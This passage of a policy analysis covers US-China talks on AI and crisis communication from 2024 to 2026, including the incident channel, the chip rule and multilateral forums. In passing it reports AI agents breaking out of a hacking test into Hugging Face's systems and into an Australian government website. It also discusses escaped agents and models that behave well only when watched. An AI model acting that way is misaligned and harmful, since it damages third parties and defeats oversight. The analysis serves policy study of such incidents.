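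The US government answers that international law allows the patrols and that a collision kills people no matter who is in the right. The 2001 collision killed a Chinese pilot. Both governments have a point, but they are arguing about different things, and a phone call cannot settle whether the American plane should have been there. The Soviet navy had less reason to make China's objection by 1972, because its own ships were following American carriers around the world.

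Some calls go unanswered for reasons other than protest. *Chinese Crisis Management* (Gudgel, 2004) summarises a 2004 conference at which experts emphasised that Chinese leaders decide by consensus within the Communist Party. A general who answers before they have agreed on a position risks saying the wrong thing, so not answering is safer. An American official whose call goes unanswered cannot tell whether Beijing is angry or still deciding what to say. The early confusion in Moscow over Chernobyl suggests a third possibility, that the people being called do not know what has happened either.

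### The working group of November 2026

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Beijing was the side that wanted more crisis communication. China proposed a memorandum on it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much the memorandum should cover, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, which relays South China Morning Post reporting. On 26 September, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would speed up work on the memorandum. Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* notes that American statements after the summit did not mention the plan.

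The crisis-communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. China's defence ministry counted this as the group's fourth meeting, which fits a series that began in 2020, though some newspapers called it the first. Cynthia Karras, who handles China policy at the Pentagon, led the American side, and a senior colonel, Wang Wei, led the Chinese. They discussed more channels and ways to exchange information quickly, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. Experts cited by Kommersant think the group meets at too low a rank, and that existing arrangements suit an accidental collision better than a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

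Two weeks later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. KJZZ reported that Trump's trip mostly produced agreements to keep talking, including one with Russia on reducing nuclear risks. In the same week, Chinese and US officers held their regular maritime talks in Shanghai and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

China has recently become interested in crisis communication, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it treats contact only as a favour. Its forces now operate further from home and have more to lose from an accident, as the Soviet navy did around 1970. Beijing may also want a memorandum because a signed document makes the relationship look stable. The next dispute over Taiwan will test this interest by showing whether Chinese officers answer calls.

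### When governments answer

The Chinese general took Milley's call in 2020 because his side was afraid and wanted information. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, when American calls went unanswered, China felt wronged and the Americans wanted to explain themselves. An AI incident could easily look like those three. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would be getting a call from the country it blamed, and refusing it would be an obvious way to show anger.

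China lost little by refusing in those cases because waiting did not make the damage worse. The bombs had already hit the embassy, and China already held the American crew. If the agents were still spreading through the grid, China would lose by waiting, and it might answer much sooner. A written notice would also help, since a technician can read it before leaders decide whether to accept a call.

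Governments that cause accidents have their own reasons to stay silent. Soviet leaders took nearly three days to confirm the Chernobyl accident in 1986, even though they knew other countries would detect the radiation. Foreign governments may have no comparable way to detect the theft of an AI model, or the escape of an AI agent whose owner stopped it in time. A government that expects nobody to find out about such an incident has much less reason to report it than Moscow had.

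## The US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

By early December 2026, American and Chinese officials had held two confirmed rounds of formal talks on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. Their presidents had also discussed AI at summits. The record is short, but these are the only official talks between just the two leading AI powers, so they are the closest thing to a direct test of whether a forum can slow the two countries down.

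### Geneva, May 2024

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to hold the Geneva talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology policy specialists, led the Americans. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese. Officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency and the internet regulator supported him, but the people who usually negotiate on AI rules for China did not lead the delegation.

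The choice of delegates suggests that the two governments had different aims, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Washington wanted specialised talks on safety and misuse, while Beijing treated AI much as it had treated climate change, as an area where cooperation could steady the whole relationship.

The Americans objected to the misuse of AI, including by China, which probably meant surveillance and disinformation. China's main grievance was the limits on chip sales, but American officials had said before the meeting that these were not up for negotiation. The two governments also disagreed about who should make international rules. China wanted the United Nations at the centre, while the United States avoided even the words "rules" and "standards". Both called the meeting constructive, but they issued no joint statement and started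 no joint project.

On the day of the meeting, Biden announced that he would raise tariffs on Chinese chips from 25 to 50 per cent and on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent. A week earlier, his administration had cancelled licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. Ten days after the meeting, China set up its new chip fund. Governments prepare such measures over months, so none of them was a response to the Geneva talks, but neither government seems to have thought the talks were worth delaying them for.

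In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round of talks at a suitable time, but it never took place. The American election was ten weeks away, and Beijing had little reason to settle anything with a president who was about to leave office. The two sides also had different aims, which made it easy to let the talks lapse. The Americans had wanted to discuss technical risks but had met a delegation led by diplomats, and the Chinese had won no concessions on chips.

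### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike.

The United States gave up nothing, because it had already adopted the same policy in 2022. The public promise was new for China. In 2021, Schmidt's commission had urged Washington to seek it, and less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to make it. Beijing probably gave up little too, since few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

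The statement doesn't cover some riskier uses of AI, such as using it to tell a president whether missiles are on their way. A president who launched because of a false warning would still count as "in control" under the statement. Neither government can inspect the other's command system, so neither can check that the other is keeping the promise.

AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva dialogue with the nuclear statement. That is plausible, because officials who had discussed AI risks for a day in May would have known where they might agree by November. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also met China's foreign minister regularly, and those meetings could have produced the statement instead.

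In December, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the two governments began exchanging restrictions on chips and minerals. Trump took office the following month. According to Geopolitechs, his administration showed little interest in restarting talks on AI safety and negotiated with China mainly about chips and computing power. AI safety came up again only after he and Xi agreed a tariff truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025.

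### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The United States can threaten to retaliate if China uses such a model against an American power grid, but it can't threaten a criminal gang it has not identified.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. In a CNBC interview, Bessent called Mythos a sudden jump in ability and predicted similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He said that the two "A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol to keep such models away from "non-state actors" (groups such as criminals and terrorists). AI Safety in China reports that Bessent counted the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements.

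Mythos worried people in Beijing too. As the summit opened, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy institute, published an essay that cited the model as an example of how fast the risks were growing. The essay argued that only China and the United States could lead a worldwide response.

But some prominent Chinese experts had wanted talks before Mythos appeared. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for reviving the official dialogue, and at Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, had urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. So Mythos probably did more to change minds in Washington, where the administration had let the subject drop for over a year, than in Beijing.

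The two governments can easily share the aim of keeping dangerous models away from criminals, because neither gains if a gang gets one and both can guard their models without slowing development. However, the burden would fall mostly on China, because it promotes open models, which criminals can download too, while leading American companies generally keep their best models on their own servers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by AI Safety in China, warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open models. She added that China would not let the United States fit it into risk rules that Americans alone had written.

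The two governments presented the result differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" between the countries. Two days later, China's foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, which the White House had not yet formally announced. When Fox News asked Trump about guardrails, he said he wanted some but that they were hard to put in place while the two countries were competing.

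Bessent gave the American lead as a reason for talking. He described the United States as the undisputed leader and the Chinese as far behind but still very advanced. This supports Kyle Chan's suggestion that confidence in the lead made Trump willing to approve talks. Washington may therefore lose interest in talks if the lead shrinks, which is when, judging by the models, both sides would be most tempted to cut corners.

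Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, by mid-July, but they started in late September. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. A US-China incident channel would cover this kind of event if the victim were in the other country.

### The September agreement

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, finally discussed AI in New York around 20 September, during their eighth round of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the whole meeting as "very successful".

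One advantage of moving the subject to the trade negotiators is that He and Bessent outrank the officials who met in Geneva and see each other often. But this also puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs and soybeans, so if the trade talks fail, the AI talks may end with them. By contrast, the Soviet and American navies' reviews survived the invasion of Afghanistan partly because the officers discussed only ships and aircraft.

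Xi then spent three days in Washington. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communication. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

The Chinese and American texts differ mainly in vocabulary. China's foreign ministry announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described the outcomes similarly but wrote "super intelligence", or SI. It said the leaders had agreed to use this name, The Straits Times reported, although the Chinese text still used "AI".

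This could matter if officials have to decide what the channel covers. A Chinese official who used the researchers' narrower definition of the term could argue that the channel doesn't cover an escaped agent like those that exist today.

Most of the practical questions were left for November. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very short in September, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It lists what the next session might settle:

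- which situations count as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control
- which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information
- what should happen if a government fails to report one
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

This looks more like a Chinese wish list than an agreed agenda. Washington was unlikely to accept penalties for failing to report, and Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

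On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. She told the reporter to ask the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. Her ministry had led the Chinese side in Geneva, but it was apparently no longer in charge of the talks.

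### Bessent's speech

On 10 November, nine days before the presidents were to meet in Shenzhen, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents.

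Bessent, the American official in charge of the talks, also acknowledged that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" and that they would go on competing for technological leadership. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development, which is what supporters of forums hope for.

Comparing tests could still make development somewhat safer. If American testers showed their Chinese counterparts how to identify a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being watched, Chinese laboratories could use the method without slowing down.

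### The chip rule of 16 November

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, released a rule to stop this. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

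The rule requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and a foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

"Large" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance. A chip's points equal the trillions of operations it can do per second times the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it has about 15,800 points. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. DeepSeek used nearly three times as many chips for the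 final training run of R1's base model. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a modest service, but probably not enough to train a competitive frontier model in a reasonable time.

The rule can also affect chips already in place. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that a data centre in Norway, for example, needs permission from BIS if it later starts renting those chips to a Chinese company above the limit. Sellers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' identities. If the data centre refuses to tell them enough, they must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence or face future restrictions.

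The United States now also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks chips are more likely to be diverted from those countries. American-owned data centres there are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so a Chinese online shop can still rent American chips for its product recommendations.

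BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Bessent therefore led the talks with China while his own department drafted the most important new restriction on Chinese AI. He apparently saw the two policies as compatible, and the rule cannot be blamed on a faction in another department that wanted to spoil the talks.

The timing probably had more to do with American politics than with the summit. The law firm Morrison Foerster mentions worldwide attention to chip smuggling and the expectation that Congress would examine the administration's record closely. Huang had also just resigned from Nvidia in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The administration could still have waited a week, as governments often do before a summit, but it chose not to.

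Just before the summit, the United States and nine partners also signed their declaration on AI supply chains. When a reporter asked about it, Mao objected to "closed and exclusive" small groups but added that Beijing and Washington were still in contact about the leaders' meeting, China News Service reported. China's foreign and commerce ministries also protested against the chip rule, but Xi still met Trump.

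### Shenzhen, 19 November

In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it always under human control. Global Times (2026) reports his remarks in some detail, along with what he and Trump said about Taiwan and trade, but doesn't mention military AI. The source for the agreement that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI is Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day.

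The scope of Bessent's wording is unclear. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and then that it should not act alone in "major military actions". The second, narrower phrase would allow a drone to choose its own target as long as a general had ordered the operation, but the first would not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained what counts as a major action, how much human participation would be enough or how anyone would check.

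Trump sounded keener on AI safety after the meeting than he had in May, when he said that competition made guardrails hard. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on sensible rules, according to UDN's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*. But he opposed international regulation of AI in a speech that same week, so it is unclear what kind of rules he and Xi could write together.

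Global Times reported that the two presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The plan could eventually give the AI dialogue a timetable.

### The missing November session

Only one report, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gives a date for the working session that the presidents had promised for November. It said that both sides had confirmed the session for 27 November and that their teams had held several rounds of preparation, in person and online. Abiri's 24 November column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, on what the dialogue should discuss next, still gave only the month in its caption.

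No public report had appeared by early December that the session had taken place. In the same two weeks, the Chinese government promptly announced other meetings with the Americans. Its navy reported on the maritime safety talks in Shanghai the day they ended, and its Commerce Ministry described the farm trade talks held in Beijing on 23 and 24 November the day after they finished, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). An AI session would have been bigger news than farm trade talks, so it was probably postponed, although the two sides may have met quietly.

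If the talks were delayed, the cause could be anything from a protest against the chip rule to a scheduling conflict. American officials would struggle to know why, as did the officials whose hotline calls went unanswered.

There was also no sign that the incident channel had started working. On 10 November Bessent spoke of an agreement to set one up, but neither government has since announced a contact point or a first test message.

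The presidents were due to meet for the fourth time in a year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The signals beforehand were mixed. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China (*US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, The Korea Times, 2026). He also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Sky News Arabia reported that US government departments then warned companies that China might seize their assets for obeying US sanctions or export controls, and that China's Commerce Ministry accused the departments of distorting the facts.

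Congress was preparing more restrictions. UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress* lists proposals for the annual defence bill that would tighten oversight of chip licences for China, track licensed chips and close gaps in the controls on cloud computing. Beijing could not settle these proposals in talks with Bessent, and Chinese diplomats were planning to meet newly elected members of both parties.

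### Continuity, commitments and competition

The talks resumed but have not become regular. The presidents discussed AI at all three of their 2026 meetings, and the only confirmed working discussion was part of a trade negotiation. China cancelled military meetings over Taiwan in 2022, but it did not call off the Shenzhen summit or the maritime talks in response to the chip rule, which is somewhat encouraging. However, the AI talks have not yet gone through a year of bad relations, and the Geneva talks did not continue after the US presidency changed hands.

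They have produced a few promises, none of them demanding:

| Promise | Who announced it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| People control decisions to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | The White House, in a written statement | Whether warning systems may use AI, and how to check |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Both governments, in writing | What to report, how fast and to whom |
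| A regular dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Both governments, in writing | When it meets and who attends |
| People take part in military decisions that use AI (November 2026) | Bessent, in a television interview | Which decisions, and whether China describes the promise in the same way |

The later promises cover more than the nuclear one but are less definite. None requires either country to delay a model, share a test result or accept an inspection. In Kydd's terms they have very low stakes, so a government that meant to race could make all of them. The incident channel could become more demanding, because a government using it would have to admit failures, and its rival could later find out whether it had left any out.

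There is little evidence that the talks moderated competition. The United States tightened its chip controls within weeks of the Lima meeting and again in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and China kept building its own chip industry. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy because they were trying to develop their own. He thought they were "probably many years behind".

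Chip controls are an imperfect measure of racing, though. Longer testing before release would be better evidence of restraint, as would a training run that a laboratory postponed because of something its government had learned from the other side. Neither government has announced anything like this. Two months was also a short time for the September agreement to have much effect.

Competition might have been worse without the talks. The Chinese government might have answered the chip rule more harshly if it had no meeting to protect. But tariffs and Taiwan probably both mattered more to it than a dialogue that had barely begun.

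Trade bargaining has loosened controls more than the AI talks have. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, and in October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals needed to make electronics and weapons. In Busan both sides suspended those measures for a year. They agreed because each could quickly hurt the other's industry, and the deal required little trust. Sky News Arabia reported that by December 2026 China had also extended its suspension of some mineral restrictions until January.

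### Other reasons for the thaw

Relations between the two governments were much warmer in late 2026 than a year and a half earlier, when they were raising tariffs on each other's goods above 100 per cent. The AI talks can't have caused most of this change, because relations began to improve with the truce of October 2025, well before the talks resumed. Better relations probably allowed the talks to resume.

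Both governments had economic reasons to keep the truce. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing, facing economic problems at home, wanted to extend it to gain time and hold off new tariffs and export controls. On that view, agreeing to discuss AI let China keep Trump interested while conceding little. Washington wanted steady supplies of minerals and, through the new Board of Trade, lower tariffs on about $30 billion of each country's goods.

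The presidents also appear to get on. CBS News noted Trump's "unusual warmth" towards Xi in Washington, and Trump praised the soldiers and children who welcomed him in Shenzhen as a sign of "great respect". His officials follow his lead. Colby, for example, linked his conciliatory language to the president's agenda. Such rapport can get a bureaucracy to act quickly, but it ends when the president leaves office.

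The trade truce is due to end on 10 January 2027. If the two sides let it lapse and their officials still meet to talk about AI, that will show the dialogue is at least partly independent of the truce. It will be much harder to tell whether anyone is meeting for the sake of AI safety if they renew the truce and the dialogue continues.

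## Multilateral and unofficial forums on AI

Between the Geneva talks of May 2024 and the New York round of September 2026, the United States and China held no formal bilateral talks on AI. Their officials met at AI summits and at the United Nations, and some of their scientists met privately. Any of these forums could help slow the race if both countries kept attending, told each other about dangers or accidents, and then changed what they did at home.

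### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed there that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Only one of the three later main declarations in the series has both American and Chinese signatures, and it is the vaguest of the four.

| Summit | Subject of the main text | United States | China |
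|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks of frontier models | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Severe risks, innovation and access | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spreading the benefits of AI | Signed | Signed |

In Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks within limits. Several of the largest published their plans in time. That was a real change, but it came from companies rather than governments, and each company set its own limits. The ministers were supposed to work towards a common view of how much risk counts as severe, but they didn't have one by the Paris summit.

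In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) describes how the Paris summit shifted its focus to business. Investors pledged sums in the hundreds of billions, and Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing statement. Vance complained about too much regulation, while the British government thought the text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security.

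In New Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The lack of commitments made it easy for the two rivals to sign together. Fortune (2026) reported that some people who had hoped for a shift in how the world governs AI left with mixed feelings.

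Kraus attributes much of the change of theme to Trump, though France had begun to shift earlier. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models, soon after the French company Mistral raised €105 million. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and former minister, warned that the cost of complying "could kill" the company. Rivalry also played a part, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about the race story may help explain why governments that believe the story would water down a declaration. On the whole, the summits seem to have followed what governments already wanted. Each host also chose its own agenda, so an important subject at one summit could be dropped by the next year.

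Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific review, now called the International AI Safety Report, and China named an expert to help advise on it. According to AI Safety in China, the Chinese institute that wrote about Mythos before the Beijing summit cited this report to argue that managing AI risks had become a global problem. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 discussion at which participants said that categories from the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. The remarks are anonymous, and sorting risks into these categories does not slow the race. Still, this is one of the few cases where a rival seems to have adopted an idea from a multilateral forum in its own rules.

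### The testing institutes

Britain and the United States both announced government institutes for testing AI around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 they joined Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which published its mission statement in San Francisco. China has never been a member, but it set up a rough counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

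In the network's first joint test, a pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes measured the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1, its ability in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second test, testers tried to get around two models' safeguards in ten languages and found the safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. In the third, in 2025, testers looked at whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. They concentrated on how to run such tests properly, because nobody had settled that yet.

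These findings matter for Bessent's plan for the two governments to compare how they test models. If allies using nearly the same method get different scores, American and Chinese testers could examine the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it is dangerous, so they would need to agree on the settings first.

The network has kept meeting, but with less talk of safety. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members agreed on that month in San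 Diego, such as publishing methods so others can repeat tests. They did not agree on how much to publish when a test reveals a dangerous ability.

They kept working on that question. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul and the network's first guidance document, which covers topics such as how to get a model to show its full ability. The Canadian institute proposed that testers explain their purpose and method openly but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. Rivals exchanging warnings would also have to decide what to disclose, and they could start from a rule that allies had already tried.

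The network provides almost no evidence about trust between rivals, though, because one of them, China, isn't a member. In July 2026 a Chinese state research academy launched its own initiative in Geneva, asking organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources. The two groups may end up developing separate methods for the same kind of testing.

### What counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has done the most work on a common form for reporting AI accidents. The United States belongs to it and China does not. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, define an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

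- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". If agents escape from a test and their owner stops them in time, the escape is a hazard. If they damage another company's servers first, it is an incident. The distinction is useful because people can learn as much from near-misses as from disasters. But the definition is much wider than a security hotline would need, since it also covers an unfair hiring program.

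Perset and colleagues designed the form by collecting 88 possible questions from four existing schemes and cutting them to 29. They kept questions that appeared in at least three schemes and added some that seemed essential. Seven are mandatory. OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* lists four of them: a description of the event, the type of harm, its severity, and how the AI system was connected to it. The optional questions cover topics such as the training data and how independently the system acted.

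Governments do not use the form to warn each other. The OECD's monitor gathers cases from the news, and its staff planned to let outsiders submit reports too. Examples in the OECD's article include a woman who lost €830,000 to a fraudster posing as Brad Pitt and a man jailed after a faulty face-recognition match. OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that cases in the press and academic publications are probably a small share of the total. A stolen frontier model would appear in the monitor only after a journalist had reported it. The nuclear convention, by contrast, requires the government that knows of an accident to make the first report.

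A government that wanted to warn others about an AI incident would find little guidance on when to do so. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that laws and policies on reporting were appearing, but that no working criteria existed for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed sharing information about AI incidents at their summit in June 2026. Their final texts did not mention the G7's own reporting scheme, under which AI companies voluntarily describe how they manage risks, although officials had updated it a month earlier.

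### The United Nations in 2026

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. A second session is due in New York in May 2027. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the General Assembly had authorised none after that.

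During the preparations, people and organisations sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put "capacity-building" first, meaning help getting the computers, skills and institutions to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. A forum that faithfully represents the world's governments may therefore press for AI to spread faster. It is reasonable for a poor country to want this, but it makes a majority for slowing down unlikely in the General Assembly.

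The Dialogue heard from a new UN scientific panel of 40 members, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The United States had voted against appointing the members. In its first report, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. It also warned that AI agents' abilities were growing faster than reliable ways to control them. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the evidence. This may keep both countries reading the reports, but it also lets governments draw whatever conclusions suit them.

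The UN Security Council is smaller, and China and the United States both have permanent seats. At its first meeting on AI, in 2023, China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor people, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The council has held a major meeting on AI every year since, but these meetings depend on which country holds the presidency that month. South Korea made AI the main event of its presidency in September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and France did much the same a year later.

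At the French meeting on 23 September 2026, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council how OpenAI's agents had broken into his company's systems. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he added that his staff had used a Chinese model to help fight them off because comparable American tools had more restrictions. The same day, Australia's prime minister told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a "global regulatory scheme" in his speech. The information about both incidents therefore came from a company and a foreign prime minister, months after the events, and not from the US government.

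Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the Council for international reporting of serious safety incidents, common testing standards and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Kratsios accepted one kind of cooperation, sharing best practices, which Bessent later offered China. Three days after the meeting, the United States and China announced their own incident channel. The meeting probably didn't lead to it, because the two governments had already been discussing the idea.

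### Rival organisations

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to found it in Shanghai, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Seven more signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University (2026). No Western country has joined. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, mainly for people from developing countries.

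Accounts differ on whether this body strengthens the UN or competes with it. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), relaying the Chinese outlet Caixin, calls it an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. Participants in the July discussion thought the body was mostly for show, with no clear commitments and few African members. They were a little unfair about Africa, because The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African states among the founders.

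The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Some participants in the same discussion feared that the two groups would harden the division of the world into American and Chinese camps. But not all smaller countries are choosing sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and became a founder of the Chinese organisation three weeks later.

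Supporters of large forums argue that rules written by two countries will lack legitimacy. Guterres said in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has warned against a closed club of technological powers. There is also a practical argument. Chips, data centres and downloaded models are spread over many countries, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would have gaps if those countries ignored it. Australia's experience also suggests that the first government to notice an escaped agent may be neither American nor Chinese.

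The record supports the critics on most other points. These forums have produced general statements, which became more general when both the United States and China signed. Governments have also used the meetings to recruit partners and criticise each other, as Washington and Beijing did at the Security Council in 2023. In July 2026 the participants Tanner and colleagues heard expected little from the General Assembly in September unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific. They were right that the two governments would have to take that step themselves.

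Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests a more modest job for the UN. It says the UN process cannot bind the United States or China, but argues that other countries could agree on shared terms, comparable classes of risk and compatible incident reports. Costa Rica proposed reaching a minimum version of such an agreement by 2027. The agreement would not slow the race directly, but it might help both powers understand the report when a third country raises an alarm.

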